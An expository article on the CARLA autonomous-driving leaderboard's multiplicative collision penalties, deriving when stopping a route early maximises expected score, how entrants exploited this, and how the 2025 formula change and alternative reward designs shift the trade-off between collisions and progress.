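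On an otherwise perfect 10-kilometre route, hitting one pedestrian loses 50 points, as much as leaving 5 kilometres undriven. Hitting a lamp post loses 35 points, so the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is about 1.4 times as large. A second pedestrian loses only 25 points and a third 12.5, because each one halves the remaining score. Collisions never reduce the score to zero, so a car that finishes after hitting ten pedestrians gets about 0.1 points, more than a car that never moves.

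This formula can also make stopping early worthwhile. Suppose that a car crashes at random, on average once every D kilometres, and that each crash multiplies its score by m. The number of crashes in x kilometres then follows a Poisson distribution with mean x/D, and the average penalty is e^(−(1−m)x/D). On a route of L kilometres, the expected score after x kilometres is

S(x) = 100 × (x/L) × e^(−(1−m)x/D)

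Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping distance:

x* = D/(1 − m)

The best stopping point, x*, is 2D for pedestrians and 2.5D for vehicles, where D is the average distance between collisions. If the route is longer than x*, the car gets a higher expected score by stopping there. In the pedestrian case, it will have hit two pedestrians on average by then. The number it has already hit doesn't change the best stopping point, because past crashes scale the possible gain and the possible loss equally.

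In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) made their car stop early to raise its score in the 2024 CARLA challenge. They estimated that infractions multiplied the score by 0.43 per kilometre on routes of about 10.3 kilometres, and calculated that the best stopping distance was 1.18 kilometres. Because the estimates were uncertain, they made the car stop after 1.5 kilometres. On long validation routes, the car completed 11 per cent of the distance and scored 5.10 with the early stop, compared with 69 per cent and 0.96 without it.

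Their formula assumes that infractions build up in exact proportion to distance, which puts the best stopping point for pedestrian collisions at 1.4D. Averaging over random crashes moves it to 2D, because a few lucky drives contribute most of the average. They also infer that all good entries stopped early, on purpose or not, since none completed more than about 18 per cent of its routes. That is plausible, though some cars may have got stuck. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a best score of 6.8 out of 100 under these rules.

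CARLA changed the formula in March 2025, explaining that entrants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their software. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new penalty as

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ × nⱼ)

where nⱼ counts infractions of type j, and cⱼ is 1.0 for pedestrians, 0.70 for vehicles and 0.60 for static objects. CARLA calls this linear, but it is a reciprocal. The first collision loses almost the same share of the score as before, and later ones lose much less. The table shows expected scores on a 10-kilometre route for a car that hits a pedestrian every kilometre on average.

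| Car stops after | Pedestrians hit on average | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| 2 km | 2 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| 5 km | 5 | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| 10 km | 10 | 0.7 | 10.0 |

Under the new formula, a longer drive always has a higher expected score, so planning to stop at a fixed distance no longer helps. But the car now gains less than 0.1 points by driving the last 5 kilometres and hitting five more people.

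The change also leaves a car that keeps track of its own collisions with an incentive to stop. If the car in the table covers the first 3 kilometres without hitting anyone, it can stop with 30 points. Driving on to the end would give it 14 points on average, compared with 3 under the old formula.

Zimmerlin and colleagues propose a normalized score that applies the factors to infractions per kilometre instead of to their total number. With the original factor of 0.5 for pedestrians, the lucky car would then average about 63 points by finishing, so driving on would be the better choice. In their own tests, they cut the factors to a fifth of their original values to keep scores in a similar range, which lowers the average to 24 and makes stopping the better choice again. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses the normalized score on long routes and the official one elsewhere.

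The early-stopping problem disappears for a competent driver, because 2D is longer than any route, but the exchange rate between collisions and progress doesn't improve. A nearly perfect car still loses 5 kilometres' worth of points for one more pedestrian collision on a 10-kilometre route, and 500 metres' worth on a 1-kilometre route.

Training rewards can use multiplication too. One design gives points only for the share of the route completed, multiplies them by a factor below one while the car breaks softer rules such as the speed limit, and ends the drive at a collision. It has no collision penalty, so a crash loses only the points for the rest of the route. Without discounting, a crash on a 10-kilometre route loses 9 kilometres' worth of points after the first kilometre and 1 kilometre's worth after the ninth. With the discount factor and step length of Toromanoff's reward, a crash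 at most points on the route again loses only about ten seconds' worth of driving.

### What the designer still has to choose

| Design | Numbers to choose | Resulting exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | Collision penalty and reward for progress | Their ratio |
| Crash limit | Maximum collisions, and over what distance or area | Zero until the limit binds, then the shadow price |
| Strict priority | The order of the objectives | Unlimited |
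| Priority with a threshold | The risk that counts as safe enough | Zero below the threshold, unlimited above it |
| Multiplicative score | A factor for each infraction, and the route length | A share of the points earned on the route |

A designer can check a crash limit against public crash records and a fixed price against official crash costs. The factor of 0.6 is the hardest of these numbers to defend or criticise because it corresponds to nothing outside the benchmark.

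Like a single penalty, a single limit on collisions does not account for their severity. Setting a separate limit for each type of victim avoids this problem, and each limit has its own shadow price.

A limit and a price can also be used together, as in Li and Okhrin's car. The limit rules out policies that crash too often, however much progress they make, and the price penalizes collisions even when the car is well under the limit. The designer then has to choose two numbers, but can base the price on crash costs and the limit on human driving.
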